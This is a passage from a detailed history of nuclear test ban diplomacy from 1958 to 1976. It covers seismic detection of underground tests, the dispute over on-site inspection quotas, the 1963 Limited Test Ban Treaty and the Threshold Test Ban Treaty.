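| Radio | The electromagnetic pulse from an explosion on or above the ground | Accurate over long distances | Lightning looks similar beyond about 1,000 km |
| Seismic | Waves travelling through rock | 90 percent of disturbances as strong as a five-kiloton explosion identified and located | Earthquakes |

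Soviet delegates generally made detection look easy and Western delegates made it look hard, but the Soviets gave way when the evidence was good. After they presented theoretical ranges for the acoustic method, three Western scientists spent the night analysing more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges, which the Soviets accepted. The Soviets resisted air sampling for weeks because they feared it would be a cover for spying. They finally agreed that a country's own aircraft could collect samples over its territory with foreign observers on board.

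Underground tests were the hardest to identify because seismologists had to distinguish them from earthquakes. In 1958 they had one accepted way to do this. They checked whether the ground first moved up or down when the P-wave arrived, which is the fastest seismic wave and travels through rock much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake happens when rock slips along a fault, which pushes outward in some directions and pulls inward in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. A clear downward first movement at even one reliable station therefore rules out an explosion. Upward first movement at every station does not prove there was an explosion, because the stations might all lie in directions where an earthquake pushed.

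The experts wanted at least five well-placed stations to record a clear first movement from each event. This requirement largely determined the size of the network. A Western calculation came to about 650 stations for explosions down to one kiloton. The Soviets had proposed 100 to 110 and suggested also using existing earthquake stations. Western delegates refused to depend on stations run by a possible violator, who could make a recorded upward movement appear downward by switching a few wires.

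William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed the compromise, a network designed for five kilotons, with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Each post would have about 30 specialists, and 15 to 20 posts would be in the Soviet Union. The experts agreed that this system could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and, in Burr and Montford's summary, 90 percent of underground tests down to five. Scoville explains that the 90 percent refers to earthquakes of that strength that the network would identify as earthquakes. This would leave between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year, any of which might be a test.

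Inspectors would have to visit the sites of those events. Even then, a deep test would be hard to prove because its debris would stay in a small pocket of rock. The inspectors would look for new shafts, tunnels and traces of heavy transport, and might have to drill many hundreds of feet for a sample.

The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The experts also argued until almost the end of the conference about whether a violator could hide an explosion's radio signal by shielding the bomb. Critics such as Teller still complained that the conference had neglected deliberate evasion, and Teller's allies soon put forward decoupling, which weakens the seismic signal of an underground test by setting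 off the bomb in a large cavity.

Before the conference, many American delegates had suspected that the Soviet Union planned to test in secret while the West held back. Scoville changed his mind in Geneva because Soviet delegates pressed for a network that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, which suggested that their government did not intend to cheat. He predicted that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a halt in testing rather than risk being caught violating it.

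### The last tests and the new data

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). He also offered to renew the halt a year at a time if an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress. Khrushchev disliked the conditions but accepted the date.

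All three countries hurried to test before the deadline. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in a series called Hardtack II, 29 of them in October and four on the last day. Testers cancelled another test when bad weather delayed it past midnight. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped as well.

Hardtack II soon caused trouble at the Geneva talks. The 1958 estimates for underground tests rested on a single nuclear explosion, Rainier, and the new series included several more. In January 1959 American delegates told the Soviets that the agreed network would reach 90 percent identification only at about 20 kilotons, not five. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records Fisk telling senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. Dulles correctly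 predicted that the Soviets would see the change as a breach of faith.

The argument depended on how strong a seismic signal a given explosion makes. Seismologists measure the signal by magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which one unit means a tenfold difference in the size of the wave. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so if a one-kiloton test has a lower magnitude than people thought, many more earthquakes could be mistaken for it.

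In late 1959 scientists from both sides met again to examine the data. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* shows how they drew different lines through measurements of the same explosions. For a yield of Y kilotons, the Americans fitted the magnitude as M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviets as M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. A one-kiloton test would therefore have a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. By the American estimate, about 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test. The Soviets' final estimate was 3,000.

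The Soviets got their higher line partly by leaving out stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth's interior weakens the waves. They also objected that the American seismometers did not exactly match the 1958 specifications. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was a good idea. He found no sign that either side was arguing in bad faith.

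Later measurements put a one-kiloton test in Nevada at magnitude 3.92, almost halfway between the two estimates. At the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries signals better, the figure was 4.45, so a test there would have been easier to detect than even the Soviet delegates claimed. American analysts had also overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. In 1962 they cut their estimate for shallow earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above from 600 a year to 170. The Soviets had challenged the original numbers, and some Air Force scientists had doubts too, but the work was so secret that finding the mistake took several years.

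The 1958 experts had also made a mistake in the other direction. Their test for an explosion relied on the first movement of the ground, which proved very unreliable because background noise often hides it. In the 1960s seismologists found a better test, which compares P-waves with the slower waves that spread along the Earth's surface. An explosion produces weak surface waves for the strength of its P-waves. In data from Nevada, earthquakes produced surface waves about 0.8 magnitude units larger than explosions with the same P-wave magnitude, or about six times as strong (10^0.8). By the late 1960s this method could do what American negotiators had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales conclude that the network proposed in 1958 would have performed far better than anyone promised.

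The American warnings therefore misled the negotiators, but this would have been hard to know in 1959. The Panel on Seismic Improvement, which Killian appointed that winter, recommended putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, adding unmanned stations in earthquake zones, and spending far more on basic research.

### The near-agreement of 1960

At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the formal American pledge expire. He declared the country free to resume testing, but said it would voluntarily hold off while talks continued. The Defense Department wanted to test, but Vice President Nixon concluded that Eisenhower could hardly announce new tests just before a planned summit and a visit to Russia.

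On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban the tests it thought it could police: tests in the atmosphere and underwater, tests at high altitude as far as monitoring allowed, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. Two days later France tested its first bomb, in Algeria. France was not part of the moratorium, and its tests gave Soviet diplomats lasting grounds to complain that a Western ally was testing while the Soviet Union held back.

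The Soviets nevertheless accepted the threshold in March, on condition that everyone also stop smaller underground tests while scientists worked together on detecting them. John McCone, who had replaced Strauss, opposed any such promise without controls, and so did the Defense Department. Eisenhower overruled them and offered a one-year moratorium on the smaller tests. The length of the moratorium and the number of on-site inspections remained for the leaders to settle in Paris in May.

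On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. The two governments lost their best chance to bargain over the problems that still stood in the way of a treaty. They had not agreed on inspections, and when the Soviets finally named a number in July, they offered three visits a year against the American demand for 20. Eisenhower also could not bind his successor to a moratorium, and conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system.

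### The Soviet resumption

John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961 and came under even more pressure to test. The CIA's director told him that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". A scientific panel that summer saw no urgent technical need to resume testing, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly disagreed. By late July, with a crisis building over West Berlin, Kennedy had ordered preparations for tests to be held no earlier than 1962. In early August he told the National Security Council that the country should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", but that opinion at the United Nations was a serious problem.

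Khrushchev, whose military was also pushing him to test, was the first to resume. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 31 August and exploded a bomb the next day. American acoustic sensors detected the explosion almost at once. The Soviet government blamed the French tests and the Berlin crisis, but the series was so large that preparations must have started well before. The series included the Tsar Bomba, which the Soviets exploded on 30 October despite an appeal from the UN General Assembly.

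On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that would require no inspectors. Khrushchev rejected it. After the third Soviet test Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume, later explaining that the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times". He wanted the first American explosion to be bigger than the first Soviet one, which yielded at least 100 kilotons, but the test on 15 September yielded only 2.6 kilotons. American atmospheric tests followed in April 1962. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) counts 178 tests by the four nuclear powers that year, a record.

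### Whether the Soviet Union exploited the halt

Many American officials felt cheated. Early in 1962 a panel led by Bethe, a supporter of the moratorium, concluded that the new series had brought the Soviets sizeable gains. Their weapons had become lighter for a given yield, and they could set off their hydrogen bombs with smaller fission bombs. The panel thought that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the halt. American laboratories had been more cautious about preparing to test. According to a former director of Los Alamos, they could not even buy cable for a test, in case the purchase looked like a plan to break the moratorium.

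The moratorium did not forbid research, and the United States built warheads at a record rate during the first two years. American officials had no proof of secret Soviet tests, and the Soviet Union left the moratorium openly, as Scoville had predicted. In December 1961, American and British experts agreed that the United States still had the overall advantage, though they thought the Soviets might gain it in two or three years if the United States did not resume testing in the atmosphere.

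The Soviet Union gained mainly from surprise. The moratorium included no means for governments to check whether others were preparing to test, so the first to decide to resume could prepare while its rivals waited. To close this gap, American negotiators proposed in March 1962 that leaders regularly declare that no preparations were under way, and that each side be allowed to inspect the other's declared test sites. The Soviets rejected the plan, which also required inspections of suspicious events.

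A more favourable view is that these years laid the ground for the 1963 treaty. Negotiators learned which tests a country could monitor from outside and which raised the problem of inspectors. Eisenhower had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere and the oceans as early as April 1959. American spending on seismology rose more than thirtyfold. Officials also learned not to expect scientists to settle a political dispute. Jacobson and Stein report that the 1959 meeting made Washington reluctant to hold such conferences, and that in 1962 the United States declined to propose another.

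Most of that progress came from the talks and the research, which did not depend on a halt. Both continued after testing resumed, and the 1963 treaty followed the most intense period of testing in history. The moratorium itself made it politically damaging to be the first to test. This restrained the United States for 20 months after its formal pledge ran out, against the advice of its military, but it did not restrain Khrushchev during the Berlin crisis. The political damage was also uneven. According to Jacobson and Stein, delegates at the Geneva disarmament talks in 1962 criticised the American decision to resume atmospheric testing much more than the Soviet series that began that August.

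## The 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space

### The argument over inspectors

By the time testing resumed in 1961, the talks on a ban covering all tests had narrowed largely to how many unexplained seismic events in the Soviet Union foreign inspectors could visit each year. The American and Soviet governments argued about this number for three years.

| Date | Yearly visits the United States wanted | Yearly visits the Soviet Union offered |
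|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | none, for a limited ban | none |

The American figure dates from May 1960, when Eisenhower's advisers settled on inspecting a fifth of the unexplained events above the proposed size threshold, or about 20 visits, according to Burr and Montford. The advisers wanted to make cheating risky and accepted that they could not make it impossible. If 100 unexplained events occur in a year and inspectors pick n of them at random, a single secret test has an n in 100 chance of a visit. If a state tests ten times, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of the sites is 1 − (1 − n/100)^10. That is 89 percent with 20 visits, 52 percent with seven and 26 percent with three. Real inspectors could have used intelligence reports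 to choose better than at random, but they might also have gone to the right place and found nothing.

The Americans could ask for fewer inspections partly because in 1962 they had cut a key estimate of Soviet earthquakes by about 70 percent. If unexplained events fell in the same proportion, six inspections would have covered about the same share of them as 20 had before. Soviet diplomats instead concluded from the new data that inspections were unnecessary.

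American officials also needed a treaty that the Senate would approve. James Goodby helped draft the American proposals. In interviews published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories, he recalled that most of his colleagues doubted the Senate would approve a treaty with three inspections but thought it might approve one with five.

The Soviet government said that inspectors would be spies. "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom," Khrushchev protested, according to Time's *Russia*. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who called for inspections were part of the same scheme. He had some grounds for suspicion, since Soviet security had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who was passing secrets to the Americans and the British. American leaders also hoped that inspections would open up Soviet society, and Eisenhower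 spoke in 1959 of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the country.

In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave another reason for keeping inspectors out, writing that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, had guessed this after five hours of talks with him in July 1962. In a cable printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on those talks, Thompson wrote that Khrushchev was obsessed with American efforts to find his missile sites, but that his wish "to conceal his relative weakness" probably mattered more. Early in 1963 a British institute estimated that the Soviet Union had 75 or slightly more intercontinental missiles. By that August the United States had more than 500 long-range missiles.

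It is unclear how much Khrushchev still had to hide. He told Thompson in the same talks that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans knew where they were. But he also said that photographs could show a factory without showing what it made, and an inspector on the ground might learn more. A few visits to remote earthquake sites would hardly have let inspectors survey Soviet missiles. Still, the Soviet government had bluffed about its strength, so it had reason to fear the precedent such visits would set.

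### How the two sides got stuck at three and seven

At the end of 1962 the two sides seemed close to agreeing on the number of inspections. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three a year, believing that he was accepting an American offer. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had spoken informally that autumn with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, and the Soviets came away believing that two to four would be enough. No American record of the conversation exists, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, he had added that only two of them needed to be in areas without earthquakes, which might be where the smaller number came from.

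Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, answered that eight to ten visits was already a large reduction, and that he had hoped for a Soviet move in return. But Khrushchev had already asked the rest of the Soviet leadership to approve two or three, and now he looked as if he had been tricked. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, a Soviet official told the American editor Norman Cousins that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked". The official also claimed that Kennedy's science adviser had once said two or three visits would be enough.

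In their letters, Kennedy and Khrushchev also disagreed about where inspections could take place and where seismic stations should go. Khrushchev wanted to confine inspections to earthquake zones. Kennedy replied that an unexplained event in a place without earthquakes would be especially suspicious. Khrushchev offered three automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", on Soviet soil. Kennedy wanted some in the most active zones, around Kamchatka and Tashkent, where they could identify more of the shocks as earthquakes. Khrushchev agreed to move two of them.

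When diplomats met in New York in January 1963, the Americans offered to discuss the number of inspections if the Soviets would first say what an inspector could do on a visit. A visit would be more useful if the inspector could drill and look around freely. The Soviets wanted to discuss the number first. Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviets showed no interest in anything above three. In April Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev in a joint letter that the difference between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". The letter, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), also suggested spreading the quota over several years, so that the number of visits could vary from year to year.

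The difference of four inspections a year was probably not the only obstacle to a ban on all tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, opposed a complete ban, whatever the inspection quota, unless it allowed tests too small to detect. They wrote in April that the United States could keep its superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments". Burr and Montford think other problems would have blocked an agreement even if the two sides had agreed on a number. Goodby's doubts about the Senate support this view.

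### From the missile crisis to Khrushchev's July speech

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States forced the Soviet Union to remove nuclear missiles from Cuba, frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. In their last messages of the crisis, each proposed a new effort on arms control. Khrushchev argued in a December letter that after Cuba, stopping tests should be "a far simpler question".

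The crisis gave the leaders a motive to agree, but by spring they were stuck again over inspectors. The United States and Britain had already proposed a limited treaty on 27 August 1962, two months before the crisis, alongside a draft ban on all tests. The limited draft covered tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Goodby and Thomas Pickering, then a junior diplomat, wrote most of it that summer. The Soviets rejected both drafts but accepted the limited one a year later with few changes, so changes in Moscow mostly explain the treaty.

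A private channel between Kennedy and Khrushchev helped. It ran through Cousins, who edited the *Saturday Review* and had helped found SANE, the best-known American group against testing. Cousins saw Khrushchev in December 1962 on an errand for the Vatican, and Kennedy had asked him to say that Washington wanted a treaty. In April 1963 Cousins went back and spent six hours with an angry Khrushchev, who finally accepted that the quarrel over numbers was "an honest misunderstanding" and said the next move was Kennedy's. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech proposing an end to the Cold War, and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used.

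Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He announced that senior American and British envoys would go to Moscow to negotiate, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet press printed the speech in full. Khrushchev later called it the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech.

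On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. He had rejected such a ban for years, most recently when he turned down the August draft. He also asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the two military alliances in Europe.

The Soviet test programme may partly explain Khrushchev's timing. In July 1962 he had hinted to Thompson that a ban might be possible once the next Soviet series was over. That series ended in December, and in July 1963 he told the Western envoys that there had been enough tests and it was "hardly necessary" to continue them. The American position had changed little in the meantime, but the Soviet Union had exploded well over a hundred bombs since it resumed testing.

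Khrushchev also had a quarrel with China. Mao Zedong's government rejected his policy of coexistence with the West, and Chinese envoys arrived in Moscow for talks on 5 July, while he was preparing to receive the Americans. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, thought the quarrel was Khrushchev's main reason for wanting a treaty. In a cable quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks, he predicted that Khrushchev would get as many countries as possible to sign, leaving China looking like the only one that refused. The wife of the Soviet foreign minister said much the same to the American ambassador at a reception. The CIA thought Khrushchev also wanted calmer relations in Europe so that he could cut military spending.

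Roger Hilsman, an official in Kennedy's State Department, argued that Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba because he was behind in the arms race, at odds with China and short of money. Khrushchev still had all three problems after he withdrew the missiles, and a treaty was another way of dealing with them. This explains his change of mind better than fear alone does, since the fear had peaked eight months before he acted. The journalist I. F. Stone quoted Hilsman's argument in a long attack on the treaty in The New York Review of Books in 1970.

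### Ten days in Moscow

The talks opened in the Kremlin on the afternoon of 15 July. Khrushchev said at once that he would allow no inspections, not even the two or three he had offered before. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared the American promise that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, and Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

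Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, said they would prefer a ban on all tests but would accept one that covered only the atmosphere, underwater and space. That settled the main question in a little over three hours. The Soviets had evidently decided beforehand. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American team, recalled that the team telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, who were the experts on underground tests, and none answered.

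Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. The inspection quota had concerned only explosions that looked like earthquakes, and aircraft and acoustic sensors could already detect tests in the air from outside the country. Even the Joint Chiefs considered on-site verification "no longer applicable" if underground testing stayed legal, according to the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*. The treaty therefore sets up no inspectorate, monitoring network or international organisation. Each country monitors the others with its national technical means.

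This monitoring had weak spots, especially in space. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, later recalled military men warning him that the Soviets might test behind the Moon. The United States planned satellites to watch for explosions in space and launched the first pair a week after the treaty took effect. But testing far out in space would have been slow and expensive, and a country could do most of the same work legally underground.

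The Soviet draft named France as a party, but Khrushchev agreed to remove the reference because France was not at the talks to speak for itself. The Western draft would have allowed nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which the Atomic Energy Commission hoped to use to dig a new Panama Canal. Khrushchev thought that people around the world would not understand such an exception, and nobody could easily tell a civil explosion from a weapon test. On 17 July the Americans gave up the exception in return for a clause allowing parties to withdraw.

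The withdrawal clause mattered to Washington because the Senate would want a way out if China began testing. The American wording let a country withdraw if another country's nuclear explosions threatened it. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused to mention explosions, possibly because everyone would read it as a reference to China. The negotiators settled on "extraordinary events" that were related to the treaty's subject and put a country's supreme interests at risk, which everyone could still see meant events such as another country's nuclear tests.

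Khrushchev did not get the non-aggression pact he wanted. West Germany feared that it would amount to recognising East Germany, and the Americans did not want to quarrel with an ally over the pact. In the final communiqué, the three governments promised only to consult their allies about it. The envoys initialled the treaty on 25 July, ten days after talks began, and ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

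The treaty bans every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, underwater or in space, whether or not it is a weapon test. Its parties may test underground unless the explosion spreads radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a State Department summary on a nuclear history site, the treaty has no expiry date, any state can join, and each of the three original parties can block an amendment.

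### China, West Germany and France

Kennedy wanted the treaty partly to keep other countries from getting the bomb. In March 1963 he said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and called that the greatest danger he could see. Only four countries had tested by then. He worried about China in particular. American officials considered military action against the Chinese bomb programme, and Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether the Soviets might join in.

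Khrushchev avoided discussing China with Harriman. When Harriman raised the subject on the first afternoon, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. He later told Harriman that the Chinese would become "more restrained" once they had nuclear weapons. Khrushchev himself was worried about West Germany. The United States was proposing a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that its European allies would run together. The Americans thought the fleet would stop the Germans from wanting their own bombs, but the Soviets thought it would bring Germans closer to being able to fire nuclear weapons.

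Each superpower wanted to restrain the other's ally but could not fully control its own. Both could offer a treaty against atmospheric tests without admitting this. West Germany signed, although its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained bitterly to McNamara that nobody had consulted him. More than a hundred other states also signed.

China and France refused to sign the treaty. Chinese leaders saw it as a plot by the superpowers to keep the bomb to themselves, and thought the Soviet Union had joined it against China. Harriman's instructions give this view some support. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, fourteen months after the signing, and continued testing in the atmosphere.

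Kennedy tried harder with France. He wrote to President de Gaulle that the United States would explore alternatives that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, clearly hinting at help with bomb design. De Gaulle refused, saying that accepting help with conditions on how France might use its weapons was incompatible with sovereignty.

American officials overestimated how much the treaty would do to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons, though some had doubts at the time. Harriman told Khrushchev that no country could get a nuclear capability without atmospheric testing. Some of Kennedy's advisers knew that a country could develop a weapon with underground tests alone, but thought a limited ban was still "worth a try". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Kennedy had created, did not expect even a complete ban to stop proliferation by itself. It did think a complete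 ban would put pressure on China and France to stop testing early, but Burr and Montford point out that this was wrong.

The treaty still allowed new states to develop nuclear weapons. India signed it in 1963 and exploded its first device underground in 1974 without breaking the ban. Underground tests cost more and need more skill, so the treaty probably made a bomb programme harder and more expensive. But the countries that most wanted a bomb either refused to sign or accepted the extra burden. A better argument for the treaty is that it led to stronger measures. The Americans raised the idea of a pact against spreading nuclear weapons during the test ban talks, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

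### The price of ratification

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and he could not expect to get it if the Joint Chiefs testified against it. According to Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter and biographer, the Chiefs had approved the talks in advance because they assumed, as with all disarmament proposals, that nothing would come of them. When the talks produced a treaty, the Chiefs hedged. McNamara spent several days going over it with them point by point.

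On 12 August the Chiefs accepted the treaty with four conditions, which became known as the safeguards. Kaysen later called this a "high price".

| Condition | What the government promised |
|---|---|
| Underground testing | A "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme to improve weapons |
| Laboratories | Modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists |
| Readiness | Facilities to resume atmospheric testing quickly |
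| Monitoring | Better equipment to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese progress |

These were promises from the American government to its own military, so the Soviet Union had no say in them. The United States spent between $1.6 billion and $3 billion keeping ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests, until Congress ended the programme in 1993.

The readiness promise dealt with the military's main complaint about the moratorium, that the Soviets had prepared to test while the Americans waited. The government went further by promising a vigorous program of underground testing, which the treaty merely allowed. In August, while the Senate was considering the treaty, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were preparing larger underground tests.

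Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued to the Senate that the treaty would help the United States stay ahead of the Soviet Union. Underground tests were harder and more expensive than tests in the atmosphere, and the United States had much more experience with them. Limiting the Soviets to underground tests, he said, would "at least retard Soviet progress". He planned to have over 1,700 long-range missiles by 1966. When a senator asked whether the treaty might hold the military budget steady, McNamara said it should have no important effect on the budget. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, thought the budget would probably go up.

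This way of presenting the treaty answered the people who could have stopped it, though it was strange after Kennedy had just described the treaty on television as a step away from war. Edward Teller campaigned against the treaty, and the Soviets' lead in very large bombs worried the Joint Chiefs. A citizens' committee that Cousins helped to run worked to win public support. In July 1961, a Gallup poll had found Americans in favour of testing by two to one. By September 1963 the treaty had wide public support, and on 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. It entered into force on 10 October.

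### What happened to testing and fallout

The yearly counts below come from the Arms Control Association's tally. The first column includes the few tests underwater and in space.

| Year | Atmospheric | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | 116 |
| 1961 | 59 | 12 | 71 |
| 1962 | 117 | 61 | 178 |
| 1963 | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| 1964 | 1 | 59 | 60 |
| 1968 | 6 | 73 | 79 |
| 1974 | 10 | 45 | 55 |

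The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had exploded 455 bombs in the atmosphere, underwater or in space before the treaty, and have exploded none there since. France and China carried out all the later atmospheric tests. France carried out 46 of these, all in the South Pacific, the last in September 1974. China carried out 23, the last in October 1980.

Radiation from fallout declined after the superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere. The United Nations committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. By the end of the century it was about 0.005 millisieverts. The decline took years because debris from the large tests of 1961 and 1962 was still coming down from the upper atmosphere, and some of it, such as strontium-90, decays slowly. French and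 Chinese tests added more fallout, but far less than the superpowers' tests had.

Some of this credit belongs to the informal halt that came before the treaty. The Soviet Union held no tests in 1963, and Kennedy had made his pledge in June. But the earlier halt, which began in 1958, collapsed after less than three years, while the treaty has held for more than sixty, through crises that gave governments at least as much temptation to resume testing as Berlin did in 1961. A government that wanted to test in the atmosphere again would have had to withdraw publicly from an agreement that most of the world had joined, and it had little reason to do so while it could test underground.

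Compliance with the rule about debris crossing borders was weaker. The Atomic Energy Commission told Stone in 1970 that it had detected radioactivity that leaked from three Soviet underground tests. On a strict reading, those tests broke the treaty if the debris left Soviet territory. Neither superpower treated such leaks as a reason to abandon the treaty.

Stone argued that the treaty had made the arms race worse. In his account, testing "merely moved underground", where the United States developed missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and warheads meant to shoot down other missiles. The commission told him that the United States had held 98 tests before the treaty and 210 since, but those figures left out many secret tests. The fuller count is 347 American tests by the end of 1963 and 275 in the next six years. The yearly rate did rise, from about 18 to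 about 46, but the earlier average includes the slow start of the 1940s and the moratorium.

States held 61 underground tests in 1962 and averaged 56 a year in the eleven years after 1963. The treaty removed the atmospheric tests and left underground testing at about the rate it had already reached. Total testing fell much more in the Soviet Union, from 79 tests in 1962 to about 16 a year in the six years after the treaty, than in the United States, where it fell from 96 to about 46. McNamara had told the senators to expect roughly this.

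The missile build-up is also hard to blame on the treaty. Stone himself noted that the Kennedy administration had chosen its target of about 1,700 missiles in 1961, two years before the treaty. Several of the weapons he disliked would have been easier to develop if atmospheric testing had stayed legal, which is why the Chiefs had wanted to keep testing in the atmosphere.

His argument about politics was stronger. The campaign against testing had won wide support because strontium-90 turned up in babies' milk. Once the milk was safer, he wrote, people lost interest, and the danger of nuclear war could not move them in the same way. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, also found that the treaty's success weakened public pressure for a complete ban. Governments had even less reason to hurry toward one. The United States kept learning from other countries' atmospheric tests.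 The National Security Archive describes an American programme called NICE DOG that collected data from French tests, although State Department officials objected that this was tantamount to "participation".

Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant public health success, but they also say it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. The second depends partly on what else Kennedy and Khrushchev could have signed. They could not have agreed to ban all tests in Moscow in July 1963, because Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections and the Joint Chiefs would have fought a ban without them. Without the limited treaty, there would probably have been more testing everywhere.

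As a middle course, the treaty could have limited only large underground explosions, which seismometers outside the Soviet Union could already detect without inspectors. Harold Brown, a scientist who advised the American negotiators, had suggested in 1959 banning underground tests above about 100 or 150 kilotons. American and British officials briefly discussed a quota of underground tests before the Moscow talks but dropped the idea, and the safeguards then committed the United States to testing vigorously underground. The superpowers agreed on a cap of 150 kilotons only eleven years later.

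## The 150-kiloton limit and the dispute over measuring it, 1974 to 1990

### How the limit came to be 150 kilotons

In early 1974 the Soviet Union was pressing for a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States resisted, citing doubts about verification and the need to keep its warheads reliable. In March the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to seek a limit on the size of underground tests instead. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had hoped to sign an agreement on long-range missiles when Nixon visited Moscow that summer, but neither could settle the arguments inside his own government in time. A test treaty would give them something else to sign. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, adds that both governments wanted to strengthen détente, the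 easing of tension between them.

The delegations wrote the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in five weeks but left the yield limit blank. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the Americans chose the figure they proposed. The head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight, Kissinger learned that the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150, and he raised the American figure before the Soviets had replied. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 3 July 1974.

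*DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban*, a June 1974 paper by the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, explains the choice of limit better than verification does, since seismometers outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. The two agencies wanted a treaty that would let them modernise American nuclear forces and certify the weapons already deployed. A limit of 150 kilotons restricted them little, because larger explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, and a test of several megatons in Alaska in 1971 had caused a public uproar. The Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya, where American officials thought it had tested underground at up to about three megatons.

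The limit took effect only on 31 March 1976, to leave time for a second treaty on explosions for civil purposes. In the meantime the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the limit. The director of the Livermore laboratory told the Senate in 1987 that these tests had supplied enough data to certify the yields of the MX and Trident II missile warheads and the B83 bomb. He assumed that the Soviets had done the same.

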